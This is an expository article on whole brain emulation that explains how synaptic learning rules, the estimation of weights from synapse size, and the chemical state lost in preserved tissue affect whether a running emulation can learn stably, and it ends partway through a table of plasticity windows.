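# Learning and plasticity rules in whole brain emulation: keeping a running emulation stable while it learns

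## What a brain scan leaves out

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer so closely that the copy behaves as the original would, and for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out what is still the basic method: scan the brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this for a human, or even convincingly for a worm.

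With whole brain emulation, a neuroscientist could stop, alter and rerun a brain in ways that no living brain allows, and a psychiatrist could test a treatment on the emulation before giving it to a patient. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention back-up copies of people. Others hope that a machine with the architecture of a human brain would be easier to align with human values than other AI systems.

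Most of these uses need the copy to keep running for a while, and a brain changes as it runs. A back-up of a person would be a poor one if it could never learn a new name. The recipe is incomplete here because a scan records a brain's state at one moment and gives only indirect evidence of how it would change.

### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical and chemical signals from other cells. When its voltage passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond, which travels down its output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). The synaptic weight is how strongly one neuron's signal affects the next. The connectome is the map of which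 neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

Synaptic weights change with use. A burst of intense activity can strengthen a synapse for hours or much longer, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP). Other patterns of activity, often slower and less intense, weaken it, an effect called long-term depression (LTD). Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Neuroscientists call all these changes plasticity, and most think they are the main physical basis of lasting memory.

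A model can imitate a brain's behaviour without any of this machinery. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. In the report's terms, the diary model is a simulation because it matches only outputs, while an emulation must also match the internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

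### Forward dynamics and update rules

Sandberg and Bostrom give this distinction a mathematical form. Let x be the state of the brain, I the input from the senses and O the behaviour that comes out. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with dynamics F, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's dynamics, f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

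Their main hypothesis is that nobody needs to understand the brain as a whole in order to build such a thing. A builder needs a database of all the relevant low-level facts about the brain, and knowledge of the "local update rules" that carry it from one moment to the next. Plasticity enters the roadmap's basic scheme as part of that second item. But the phrase covers everything from a spike to the growth of a new synapse, and for an emulation that must run for years it pays to split it. Write s for the fast part of the state (voltages, ion concentrations, chemical signals such as dopamine) and w for the slow part (long-term weights and wiring). The single equation becomes two:

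s(t+1) = f₁(I, s(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = f₂(s(t), w(t)).

The first line describes the forward dynamics, which are how neurons in a given brain respond to input within milliseconds to seconds. The second contains the update rules in a narrower sense, which describe how activity, chemistry and time change the brain itself. A frozen-weight emulation keeps the first line and replaces the second with w(t+1) = w(t).

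Whether a model with frozen weights still counts as an emulation depends on how long it runs. A real brain's long-term weights hardly change in two seconds, so freezing them introduces little error. But they change a great deal over a month, and by then the frozen model follows different dynamics from the brain it came from.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude, and the timescales overlap in real synapses. LTP, for example, starts quickly and can last far longer than the hours shown.

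| Process | What changes | Typical timescale | In a frozen-weight emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synaptic currents | Voltage across the cell membrane | Milliseconds | Runs |
| Short-term plasticity | How strongly a synapse responds just after recent spikes | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Can run |
| LTP and LTD | The lasting weight of an existing synapse | Minutes to hours | Frozen |
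| Growth and pruning | Which synapses exist at all | Days to weeks | Frozen |

Errors in the two equations also behave differently. A neuron's voltage settles back towards rest soon after each input, so a small mistake in it often fades. A mistake in w stays, and the next update starts from it. As an invented example, suppose a faulty rule made every weight decay by an extra 0.1 per cent per hour. In an eight-hour test, each weight would lose less than one per cent, which an experimenter could easily miss. After thirty days, it would have lost just over half.

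Even so, an emulation need not match its original spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the details of two runs have nothing in common. They therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise. A learning emulation may thus form different memories from its original, provided it forms them in the way the original would have.

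### One instant of a process

Mapping a brain at the level of single synapses destroys it. In the usual procedure, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that digitizing the wiring of one fruit fly's brain took five years. The resulting map shows the brain only as it was at the moment of fixation.

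A scan can show that a synapse is large, and therefore probably strong, but not whether it had been that size for a year or had swelled an hour before death and was about to shrink again. Two brains that differed only in this way would look the same in the scan but would have had different weights a day later. In a living animal, researchers could look at the synapse again the next day, but a brain can be sectioned only once.

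Some of the missing information may still be in the tissue, but electron microscopy mostly misses it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, count phosphorylation patterns (small chemical tags on proteins) and receptor densities as part of the brain's state. How much of this hidden state anyone can recover from a preserved brain is a separate question.

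The missing second equation matters more than any single missing number, and a complete list of weights at one instant would not supply it. However, the rules are probably much the same in every healthy brain of a species, because they come from molecular machinery that the animals share. If so, researchers could work them out once, on living animals, and apply them to every later scan. The roadmap seems to assume something similar, since it combines a database specific to one brain with rules that are local and general.

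I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but it requires more from the scan than it may first appear. If different types of synapse follow different rules, the scan has to show which type each one is. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little about receptor types, ion channels or the proteins that distinguish classes of cell. A builder could therefore have the right set of rules and still assign them to the wrong synapses.

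### What a frozen-weight emulation could do

A frozen-weight copy of a person should be able to do a good deal if everything else in it is right. Old memories, language and skills rest largely on weights and wiring that formed before the scan, so the copy would have them as soon as it started running. It could recognize a friend. It could also follow a sentence and work through a short problem, since ongoing activity and short-term plasticity can hold information for several seconds. Freezing the weights would also prevent a faulty learning rule from corrupting the copy.

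An emulation with frozen weights could not retain anything new. The nearest human comparison is severe anterograde amnesia, as in Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes in 1953. He could still improve at a motor task with practice, though he did not remember having practised. The emulation could not improve even in this way, because all its synapses are frozen, including the ones that hold skills.

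Freezing plasticity would also alter the person's normal state of mind, because it would disable the slow changes that living brains use to correct themselves as well as those they use to learn. For example, living brains reduce excitability where activity has run high for days. A frozen emulation would also never adapt to a mismatch between the model and its new artificial senses. These are inferences from how brains work, since there is no human emulation to test them on.

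Frozen weights are enough for some purposes. An experimenter who wants to know which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts towards sugar needs only about a second of simulated activity, and can reset the model before each trial. Frozen weights become a problem when the emulation is meant to be a continuing individual.

### Is plasticity part of the minimum?

Researchers who work on definitions of whole brain emulation have not settled whether an emulation must learn. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including one for plasticity. The lowest level is a completely static network, followed by limited plasticity, such as the short-term kind, and then more extensive plasticity, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity. This is a family of rules in which the order and spacing of two neurons' spikes determine how the weight between them changes. The highest level is "full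 dynamic plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections". A separate scale for learning horizon runs from no learning through seconds and days to years.

The same survey defines a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model must have before it counts as an emulation at all. As its web summary, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives the conditions, the model must

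- cover approximately all neurons
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- include a diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit without a shape
- operate at the timescale of spikes.

Plasticity is not on that list. Read literally, it admits a model whose synapses never change.

Max Schons, who led the project, sets a stricter standard when he writes under his own name. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) requires complete growth and pruning of connections for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he argues that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity. The project's leaflet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), includes "how connections change over time" in its definition of a brain emulation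 model and lists plasticity under exploratory technology in its list of things to fund.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The minimal list is an entry requirement, and its makers stress that meeting it doesn't show that a model is accurate. It may well be the right requirement for a run of a few seconds. But the definition in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, requires a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales, which no frozen model could do.

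The survey offers little guidance on how to model plasticity. It gives "only a glimpse" of neuromodulation and neuroplasticity, according to its preface, and its introduction lists synaptic plasticity rules among the things that could prove necessary, along with glial cells, hormones and several others. The best recent overview of brain emulation therefore mostly omits the half of the problem that determines how an emulation behaves after its first minute.

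### Where the models stand in late 2026

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most advanced whole-brain model built on a real connectome, that of the fruit fly. Each of its roughly 140,000 neurons is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires on reaching a threshold. The model takes its about 50 million synaptic connections from the wiring map, and each neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether its synapses excite or inhibit. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding, in reasonable agreement with real flies.

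That result is notable for a model with such simple neurons, but it covers only forward dynamics. Schons lists learning among the things the model fly did not do, along with flying, socializing and singing.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, put this brain model into a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop in which events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, a handful of output neurons steer the body, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The fly walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The company says that "plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" from the underlying brain model. It describes no rule that would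 change a weight during a run, so the embodied fly is best read as a frozen-weight model.

Eon's system did include learning, but in the body controllers rather than the brain. The controllers had already been trained to imitate real fly movements, and Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a news report on neuroscientists' reactions, gives a somewhat different account, in which the company used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to join the parts.

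A trained layer between brain and body makes the behaviour hard to interpret. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated this by connecting a model of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and training an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked even though the connectome came from a worm. Shiu partly accepted the criticism, telling The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The same problem applies to any claim that an emulation has learned something, because the improvement could be in the trained layer while the emulated synapses remain unchanged.

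The leading example for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is BAAIWorm, a Chinese project that connects a model nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings in a closed loop. Schons presents it as a model of locomotion and calls the behaviour of current worm models limited and often inaccurate. He doesn't mention any learning in BAAIWorm, but that is weaker evidence than Eon's explicit statement about the fly, and it doesn't settle whether any weights change during a run.

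The newest large brain map is the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which a team from the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other partners formally published on 3 September 2026 after a preprint. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports more than 166,000 neurons, compared with about 140,000 in the 2024 map of a female brain, which did not include the nerve cord. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) presents the map chiefly as a way to compare the sexes synapse by synapse.

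A map is static, so its weights do not change. The nerve cord should still help modellers, because Eon lists its absence as one of the gaps in its simulated fly. The gain for plasticity is smaller. Two adult brains can now be compared, but they came from different flies, each mapped at a single moment. If a connection differs between them, we cannot tell from the maps alone whether the cause is sex, individual development or something one of the flies learned.

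No whole-brain model described here has been shown to learn through its own synapses. The obstacle is the lack of a set of learning rules that anyone has good reason to trust in a complete connectome left running for days. Sandberg and Bostrom had already described models that combined simulated neurons with synaptic learning rules, but only in small, simplified networks. Schons says that no existing model has all the components he considers essential.

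Learning over long periods is also hard to check and to simulate. A fruit fly lives for about two months, yet Zanichelli and colleagues find that in every species they cover, the longest brain recordings are at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's lifespan. Researchers therefore have little data to compare a slowly changing model with. Large models are also slow to run. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, with largely guessed wiring. According to Schons, they simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, or about ten hours of computing. At that rate, simulating one day of experience would take four months.

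## Reading the starting state of learning from preserved tissue

Every variable in an emulation's equations needs a starting value before the emulation can be switched on. The forward dynamics need the weights and the wiring, but voltages can start from almost any normal value because they settle within seconds. The update rules need much more. How far a synapse changes after a burst of spikes can depend on its present strength, its receptors, which of its enzymes are active and what happened to it over the last few minutes. It can also depend on how active the neuron has been compared with its set point, the level of activity to which the neuron tends to return. Even with perfect rules, wrong starting values would make the emulation learn incorrectly.

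### Synapse size as a measure of weight

Modellers usually estimate a synapse's weight from an electron microscope image by measuring the postsynaptic density, a dark patch of protein that holds the receptors on the receiving side. They also commonly measure the volume of the spine, the small knob on which most excitatory synapses sit. Spines grow from dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input.

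In the cortex, the link between a synapse's size and its strength was largely an assumption until Holler, Köstinger and colleagues measured both at the same connections and found a linear relation, in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). Schuhknecht, a member of the team, described the work in more detail in an earlier doctoral thesis, *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (2019). The researchers took slices of mouse cortex and recorded from two connected pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells. They made one fire, measured the voltage change in the other, and filled both with a stain. Then they looked for every place where the two cells met, first with a light microscope and then an electron microscope.

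The researchers recorded 59 connections, ten of which met their standards for both the recording and the anatomy. The light microscope showed 40 apparent contacts in those ten pairs, but only 16 were synapses. The average response ranged from 0.15 to 2.25 millivolts and rose with the total area of postsynaptic density between the two cells (rank correlation 0.73). Synapses further out on the dendrite lose more of their signal before it reaches the cell body. Schuhknecht corrected for this with a computer model of a neuron, and the relation held.

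Ten pairs is a small sample on which to base a conversion that a builder would apply to trillions of synapses. A rank correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation in rank unexplained. The slope of the fitted line, 7.97 ± 2.44 millivolts per square micrometre, is uncertain by about 30 per cent. The synapses in the sample were also larger than their unstained neighbours, averaging 0.071 square micrometres compared with 0.045, so the line is least certain for small synapses, which are the most common.

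Larger synapses may be stronger because they can release more vesicles, or packets of transmitter, onto more receptors. The team's statistical analysis of the responses suggested that a cortical synapse has several release sites, according to the University of Zurich. The standard view had been that each synapse releases at most one vesicle per spike.

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Markram and colleagues recorded from pairs of deeper pyramidal cells in rats and found that responses varied 20-fold, with only a weak link to the number of synapses. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* recounts that they used simulations to attribute most of the variation to release probability, the chance that a spike releases any transmitter. But their stain obscured the synaptic thickenings, so they had no good measure of synapse size. The two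 findings may be compatible, because the review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that release probability tends to rise with synapse size. It also reports that larger synapses survive longer, so size gives a builder at least a hint of how long a synapse will last as well as how strong it is now.

### How finely size records history

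Sometimes one axon (a neuron's output fibre) makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and are exposed to similar activity in the dendrite, so a reliable learning rule should leave them equally strong. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined 17 such pairs in the rat hippocampus, a region important for forming new memories. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Among 127 pairs that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 0.39, and these pairs matched no better than random ones.

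Spine heads in the tissue varied 60-fold in volume. At a precision of 8 per cent, that range allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits of information per synapse. Bartol and colleagues also asked how a synapse could be so precise when it releases transmitter so unreliably. If each spike has a 10 per cent chance of causing release, the synapse would have to average over about 1,300 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. Some molecular process would have to store that running average, and its current value cannot be read from spine size.

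The evidence from the cortex is less clear. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) reports a map of 1,960 synapses between 334 pyramidal cells in the visual cortex of one mouse. In 160 cases, exactly two synapses joined the same two cells, often on different branches. The sizes of the paired synapses had a correlation of only 0.418. The best-fitting model put each synapse in either a small or a large state, with continuous variation on top. Spines in the large state typically had about four times the volume of those in the small state.

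Paired synapses tended to share a state, with a correlation of 0.637. The continuous part of the variation was not correlated between paired synapses, but it was substantial. One standard deviation multiplied or divided a spine's volume by about 1.7. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that learning may set the state, and that much of the continuous variation is spontaneous fluctuation.

That would help emulation, since even a crude measurement can often separate large synapses from small ones. But the statistical evidence for two distinct peaks was marginal (p = 0.0425), and the peaks disappeared when the team included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the imaged block. Bartol's pairs also match far more closely than this model would predict. Hippocampus and cortex may differ, or neighbouring synapses may share local signals that distant ones do not. Until somebody settles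 this, a builder cannot know whether a 10 per cent error in a synapse's size destroys part of a memory or only some noise.

### Independent and shared errors

A neuron can have tens of thousands of synapses, as Jones notes in *Flexible Synapse Strength May Underpin Mammal Brain's Complexity*. Having so many helps a builder if the errors in the estimated weights are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then tend to cancel.

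As an invented example, take a neuron with 10,000 excitatory inputs of equal strength, and suppose that each estimated weight has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 30 per cent. Call this σ. Let n be the number of inputs active at a given moment and ρ the correlation between the errors at any two synapses. The typical error in the neuron's total input is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Active inputs | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Slightly shared (ρ = 0.1) | Fully shared (ρ = 1) |
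|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 9.9% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 30% |

The middle column is probably the most realistic. Even when the errors are only slightly correlated, going from 100 active inputs to 10,000 hardly improves the estimate. Real weights are also very unequal, so a few strong synapses dominate and the errors cancel less than the table suggests.

The slope in Schuhknecht's thesis has a 30 per cent margin, and an error in it affects every synapse that a builder converts with it. Recording conditions can also cause shared errors. The review *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* points out that the calcium level and temperature of the fluid around the tissue alter release probability, and so the measured response. A calibration from slices may therefore be off by a similar factor everywhere in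 a living brain.

The tissue's recent activity can also affect how synapse size relates to strength. *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* compared the size of synapses in cultured neurons with their content of AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory current. The relationship differed between untreated neurons and those silenced with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks spikes (P < 0.0001). If the same happens in a whole brain, synapses of equal size could have different strengths in someone who died suddenly and someone who died after a week in a coma.

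Shared errors do the most harm when they affect excitation and inhibition unequally. Suppose a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition, for a net input of 10. Overestimating every weight by 10 per cent raises the net input to 11, but overestimating only the excitatory weights by 10 per cent raises it to 20. Schuhknecht's line comes from connections between excitatory cells, so a builder would need a separate calibration for inhibitory synapses, which would have its own errors.

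Scanning errors can matter even though the brain is already noisy. In living animals, Jouhanneau and colleagues found that the response to a single spike had a coefficient of variation of 0.74 from trial to trial, and 22 per cent of spikes produced no response at all. This noise changes with every spike, so a neuron can average it out over time, whereas a scanning error stays the same and can be cancelled only by errors at other synapses.

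Independent errors can also do damage. With 100 active inputs, the error in the example is about 3 per cent for each pattern and about 4 per cent for the difference between two separate patterns. If a neuron's input differs by 5 per cent between two faces, an error of that size could easily erase its preference for one of them. Shared errors would be easier to repair, since one correction factor for each class of synapse might remove most of them. Finding those factors would probably require recordings from living tissue.

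### State that size does not show

The rest of the starting state is chemical, and it can be read only if it survives preservation. The most relevant method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in which chemical fixatives lock the brain's proteins in place before the brain is cooled for storage. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, explain that the method should keep proteins, fats, sugars and nucleic acids where they were. But it stops all activity, and the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes disappear.

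Labels can make some of the proteins that electron microscopy normally misses visible, but usually only one or two per section. Expansion microscopy is more promising. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells, spreading the tissue enough for a light microscope to resolve synapses. They also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins. One round of labelling typically shows a handful of proteins, and repeated rounds can reach perhaps twenty. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most existing connectomes contain little of this molecular information.

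The durations in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the last two columns describe what seems feasible in principle. Nobody has read all of these quantities from one brain.

| State | How long it lasts | Does fixation keep it? | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor types | Single receptors move within minutes; the mix can last days or longer | Probably | No | Yes, for the types labelled |
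| CaMKII activation | About a minute for most of it; perhaps longer for some | Probably, if fixation is fast | No | Possibly |
| Ion-channel densities | Hours to weeks for single proteins; the mix can last much longer | Probably | No | In part |
| Traces of recent activity | Under a second to several hours | Proteins yes, free ions no | No | In part |
| Set point | Days or longer, perhaps years | Unknown | No | No known label |

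Receptor types affect how a synapse learns as well as its present strength. Besides AMPA receptors, most excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which let in the calcium that starts many weight changes. Two equally strong synapses could change by different amounts after the same experience because one has more NMDA receptors. Labels can distinguish the two receptor types, but the strong fixatives that best preserve structure can also hide the parts of a protein that a label binds to.

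CaMKII is an enzyme that calcium switches on, and it helps start long-term potentiation. After a brief stimulus, most of its activity at a synapse fades within about a minute. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a fraction stays active for much longer and helps keep the synapse strong. Active CaMKII attaches phosphate groups to itself, and labels can detect this altered form. But calcium floods into neurons when a brain runs out of oxygen, so unless the fixative arrives very quickly, the labels may mostly show chemical changes caused by dying, an error that would affect the whole brain at once.

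Ion channels are the pores that determine how readily a neuron fires. There are hundreds of kinds of channel subunits, far more than current labelling can cover, and a label cannot show whether a channel is working. A builder could use typical values for each type of cell, but that would erase individual differences, some of which may come from learning. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues include lasting changes in excitability among the ways brains might store memories.

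Traces of recent activity differ in how long they last and how easily they can be read from preserved tissue. Free calcium lasts for less than a second, and fixation does not keep it in place. Synaptic tags, which mark a synapse as ready to make a recent change permanent, last for an hour or more, but their molecular make-up is still uncertain. Neurons also produce proteins such as Fos after strong activity. Fos lasts for hours and survives fixation, and laboratories routinely label it, but it shows only which cells were active, not which of their synapses were.

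Set points, the activity levels neurons return to after a disturbance, are the hardest to read because nobody knows which molecules encode them, or whether any single set of molecules does. A builder would have to use an average for the cell type from recordings in other animals. Long recordings from the same brain before preservation would be better, since a neuron's usual activity is some guide to its set point.

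### What a brain can lose without harm

In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow. The brain's electrical activity can cease completely, yet patients keep their long-term memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite this as evidence that such memories do not depend on continuous activity. They also cite an experiment with drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. The drugs disrupted a memory when researchers gave them during training or shortly after, but had no effect on recall when given six or more days later.

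A cooled patient loses electrical activity, but the receptors, the channels and whatever encodes the set points largely stay where they were. Much the same is true of sleep and anaesthesia. These cases therefore don't establish that a builder can reset everything except structure, because none of them shows what would happen to a brain if somebody replaced its set points with averages.

A better test is whether the running emulation would correct a wrong starting value before that value affected much learning. Voltages and calcium levels easily pass this test. Setting recent traces to their resting values would probably erase some memories from the last few hours before preservation, much as a concussion can, but later learning should be normal. Resetting CaMKII should be harmless unless a long-lasting active fraction keeps synapses strong, in which case old memories might slowly fade after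 the emulation started.

Errors in receptor types are more serious, because they alter how much a synapse changes during every learning event. Errors in channel densities may correct themselves, since neurons adjust their channels to hold activity near the set point, but this works only if the set point is right. If it is too low, the same process will keep pushing healthy activity down, and the rest of the emulation may not correct it.

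Cooling also makes dendritic spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear, and they reappear in the same places on rewarming, according to work that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe. If a brain cooled before the fixative reached it, the scanned connectome could lack synapses that the living brain would have restored.

### What neuroscientists believe

A prominent 2016 review of memory research claimed a clear consensus that memories reside in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested that claim in 2024 by surveying 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

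Most respondents, 70.5 per cent, agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular details. Fewer, 45.6 per cent, agreed that a perfect static snapshot of a brain, including all its biomolecules, would in principle allow someone to read out at least one specific memory, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. A majority also thought that reading out a memory would require the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some instances. This seems to conflict with the first answer, although the word "primarily" allows both to be true.

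The survey then asked respondents to assume that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had worked perfectly. They gave a median probability of 41 per cent that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 40 per cent that a whole brain emulation would accurately reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from the animal's own brain cells.

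Answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent, a split the medians don't show. The median was 30 per cent among the memory specialists and 50 per cent in the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 25 specialists finished the survey. Outside the survey, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, accept that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses, but argue that conclusive evidence is still missing. If their doubt is justified, a scan might also have to read other stores of memory, such as chemical marks on DNA.

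Only 12.1 per cent of the specialists and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded. One of the survey's three authors works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes the preservation of people after death, although the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory. The bigger limitation for emulation is that the survey asked only about memories an animal already had. It did not ask whether the emulation would go on to learn as the animal would have, which depends much more on receptor types and set points.

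## The rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken

Even with a perfect starting state, an emulation needs a rule that turns activity into changes in synaptic weight, the f₂ of the update equation. Neuroscientists have proposed many such rules, which differ mostly in their inputs: average firing rates, the times of single spikes, or the receiving neuron's voltage or calcium level. Researchers devised most of the newer rules to explain experimental results that the older ones could not, but modellers still use the older ones because they are easier to run.

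### Firing rates

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives the simplest formula for this idea:

Δw = η × x × y

Here Δw is the change in weight, x is the firing rate of the presynaptic (sending) neuron, y is the firing rate of the postsynaptic (receiving) neuron, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. If either neuron is silent, the weight stays the same.

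A Hebbian rule is enough for a simple kind of memory. In a Hopfield network, every model neuron connects to every other and is either active or silent. One Hebbian update stores a pattern of activity in the weights, and if the network later starts from a damaged copy of that pattern, it usually settles on the original. A large network of N neurons can store about 0.138N unrelated patterns and recall them with fewer than 1.5 per cent of the neurons in the wrong state, so 10,000 neurons could store about 1,380 patterns. Tyulmankov adds that capacity collapses when the patterns resemble one another. The rule also makes the weight from neuron A to neuron B equal to the weight from B to A, which is rare in real brains.

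The experimental support began in 1973, when Bliss and Lømo found long-term potentiation in the rabbit hippocampus. Later work, reviewed in *Synaptic Modification by Correlated Activity* (Bi and Poo, 2001), showed that a weak input can grow stronger if it is active together with a strong input to the same neuron, which is a plausible cellular basis for association.

The plain rule multiplies the average firing rates of two neurons. Those rates are never negative, so the rule can only strengthen synapses, and a stronger synapse makes further strengthening more likely. Because it uses averages, the rule also can't account for the effect of firing order, which Levy and Steward observed in 1983 when they stimulated a weak and a strong pathway into the rat hippocampus. The weak input grew stronger if the strong one fired at the same time or up to 20 milliseconds later, and it weakened if the strong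 one fired first.

### The times of single spikes

In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change in a synapse depends mainly on the order in which the two cells fire. *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (Bi and Poo, 1998) reports the classic measurements. The researchers grew neurons from embryonic rats in a dish for 8 to 14 days and recorded from connected pairs. They made both cells fire 60 times, once per second, with a fixed delay between the two spikes, and measured the connection again 20 to 30 minutes later.

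When the postsynaptic spike came shortly after the presynaptic one, the connection strengthened by 48 per cent on average, and it did so in 13 of 14 cases. When the postsynaptic spike came first, the connection weakened by an average of 18 per cent. Spikes more than about 20 milliseconds apart, in either order, had almost no effect. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors prevented both changes.

Let Δt be the time of the postsynaptic spike minus the time of the presynaptic one. For a single pair of spikes, the rule is

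Δw/w = a₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw/w = −a₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

The constants a₊ and a₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades with delay. Bi and Poo's review uses the 1998 data to derive a₊ = 0.0096, a₋ = 0.0053, τ₊ = 16.8 milliseconds and τ₋ = 33.7 milliseconds.

If a synapse has a weight of 1 and the postsynaptic neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the presynaptic one, the weight changes by 0.0096 × exp(−10/16.8) = 0.0053, to 1.0053. If the order is reversed, the weight changes by −0.0053 × exp(−10/33.7) = −0.0039, to 0.9961. Sixty repetitions would raise the weight by about 37 per cent in the first case and lower it by about 21 per cent in the second.

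Bi and Poo's direct fit to the 60-pair results gives a gain of 43 per cent, rather than 37, at the same delay. The figures differ because nobody measured the effect of a single pair in this experiment. The single-pair constants rest on the assumptions that every pair has the same proportional effect and that the window keeps its shape. Vignoud, Venance and Touboul (2018), in *Interplay of multiple pathways and activity-dependent rules in STDP*, challenge the usual assumption that plasticity builds up steadily with the number of pairings. They point to forms of plasticity that do not build up this way and that may serve fast learning.

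Small differences in the fitted constants can reverse the direction in which unrelated spikes change a synapse. *Temporal asymmetry in spike timing-dependent synaptic plasticity* (Bi and Wang, 2002) fits the same data with slightly different constants. For 60 pairs, it puts the maximum changes at 86 and −25 per cent, where the review has 78 and −27, and the time constants at 19 and 34 milliseconds. If two neurons each fire at random about once per second, and every pair of spikes counts, then after the same conversion to single pairs the review's constants would weaken the synapse by about 6 per cent per hour, while Bi and Wang's would strengthen it by about 13 per cent. The direction is sensitive because the net effect of unrelated spikes is the small difference between two nearly equal quantities, a₊τ₊ and a₋τ₋.

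The rule also depends on the synapse. In the 1998 experiment, only weak connections grew stronger, while weakening did not depend on initial strength. Excitatory synapses onto inhibitory neurons did not change in either direction. Other synapses have quite different windows, as the two reviews report:

| Synapse | Presynaptic spike first | Postsynaptic spike first |
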